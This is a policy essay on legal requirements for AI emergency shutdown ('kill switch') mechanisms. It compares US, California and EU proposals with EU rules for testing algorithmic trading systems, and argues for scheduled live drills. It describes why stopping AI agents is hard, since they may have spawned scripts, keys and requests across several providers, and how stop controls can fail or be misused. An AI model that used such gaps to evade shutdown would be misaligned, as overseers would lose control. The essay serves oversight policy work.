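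Every year, the firm must validate its trading systems and controls. Its risk managers write a validation report, its internal auditors (if it has any) check it, and senior management approves it. As part of the validation, the firm must test whether its systems can handle twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. It must also test its business continuity plan every year, including its policy for using the kill function, and make sure it can shut a program down without causing disorderly trading.

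If a trading firm can't cancel its own orders, the exchange must be able to cancel them at the firm's request. An AI company could make a similar arrangement with its cloud provider, but neither would know whether it worked unless they tested it separately.

| Rule | Must a stop exist? | Must anyone test it? | Does an outsider check it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | No | Only after an emergency order | Introduced in the House |
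| California's November recommendations | Yes | Yes, periodically | Yes | Not law |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Yes, before sale | Not for most uses | Passed, but postponed |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Not explicitly | The model, but not a stop | The Commission can evaluate the model | In force |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Yes | Yes, yearly | Mostly internal auditors | In force |

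The trading rules show that a legislature can require regular tests of an emergency stop without requiring firms to halt a live market. But stopping a trading firm's orders is easier than stopping an AI agent, because the firm has a list of its unexecuted orders and the exchange has its own copy. An AI agent may have started scripts, created keys and sent requests to several companies that share no list. Neither stop can undo completed actions, such as a trade or a payment.

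### When the missing part is legal

In Perez's study, about 80% of 1,213 AI incidents had no usable way to stop the AI. Fewer than 200 of those roughly 970 incidents lacked one for technical rather than legal reasons. A law requiring only the technical ability to stop an AI would have done little in the rest if nobody had the authority or duty to use it.

The 80% figure probably overstates how often AI systems lack a stop, because a collection of incidents is less likely to include systems that somebody halted before they did harm. The split between legal and technical causes is more useful to lawmakers, although it depends on how Perez sorted the cases.

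On this evidence, the emergency powers in the American proposals may matter more than the shutdown mechanisms they require. But the powers in the House bill would apply only to very large companies, and many AI incidents involve smaller ones. Companies can fill part of the gap themselves by writing down who is allowed to stop each system and who takes over when that person is away.

### Should the law require live tests?

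The sponsors' announcement cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a "guaranteed shutdown capability". One supporter, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, says companies should never deploy advanced models without "a reliable off switch". The bill as introduced would not guarantee shutdown or provide evidence of reliability, because a company could comply for years with a shutdown mechanism that had never worked. A required test would find at least some of these faults, and every competitor would have to pay for it, so no company could save money by skipping it.

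The main objection is disruption. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports concerns about how an ordered shutdown would affect businesses that depend on a model. A compulsory live drill could also disrupt them, on a smaller scale. Under the House bill, the Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rule, and whether to require gentler measures such as slowing a model down or moving its users to a backup or an earlier version.

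A law could avoid most of the disruption by scheduling full tests just before a model is released, when it has no customers to cut off, or just before it is retired, when it will soon lose them anyway. Developers replace their models every few months, so they have several opportunities a year. Between these tests, they could check individual parts in the live service and stop small groups of agents that are doing harmless work. This would leave some faults undiscovered, such as those that appear only under a full load of customers, but it seems much better than shutting down a model that hospitals are using.

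Misuse is harder to deal with. A control that can cut off hundreds of millions of people is attractive to an attacker or a disgruntled employee, and every drill teaches more people how it works. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* argues that the switch would cause the catastrophe. Much of this is an objection to having a switch at all, though, and an untested switch can be just as useful to an attacker. Drills can reduce the risk if they include a forged order to test whether staff check its source.

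Detailed test results could also help an attacker. The House bill would exempt from freedom-of-information laws any nonpublic information that companies submit. That is reasonable for a description of an unrepaired fault, but if regulators kept everything secret, nobody else could tell whether the tests were any good. Regulators could publish how long each shutdown took and what was still running afterwards, and withhold the technical details until the company had fixed the fault.

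A government could misuse the power to order a stop, for instance to punish a company it dislikes. Under the House bill, a company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and the Secretary has five days to answer, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. Under California's proposal, an order would also take effect at once, and developers could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction. Such limits matter for drills too, because an official who could demand an unannounced live shutdown at any time would have much of the same power without having to show an emergency.
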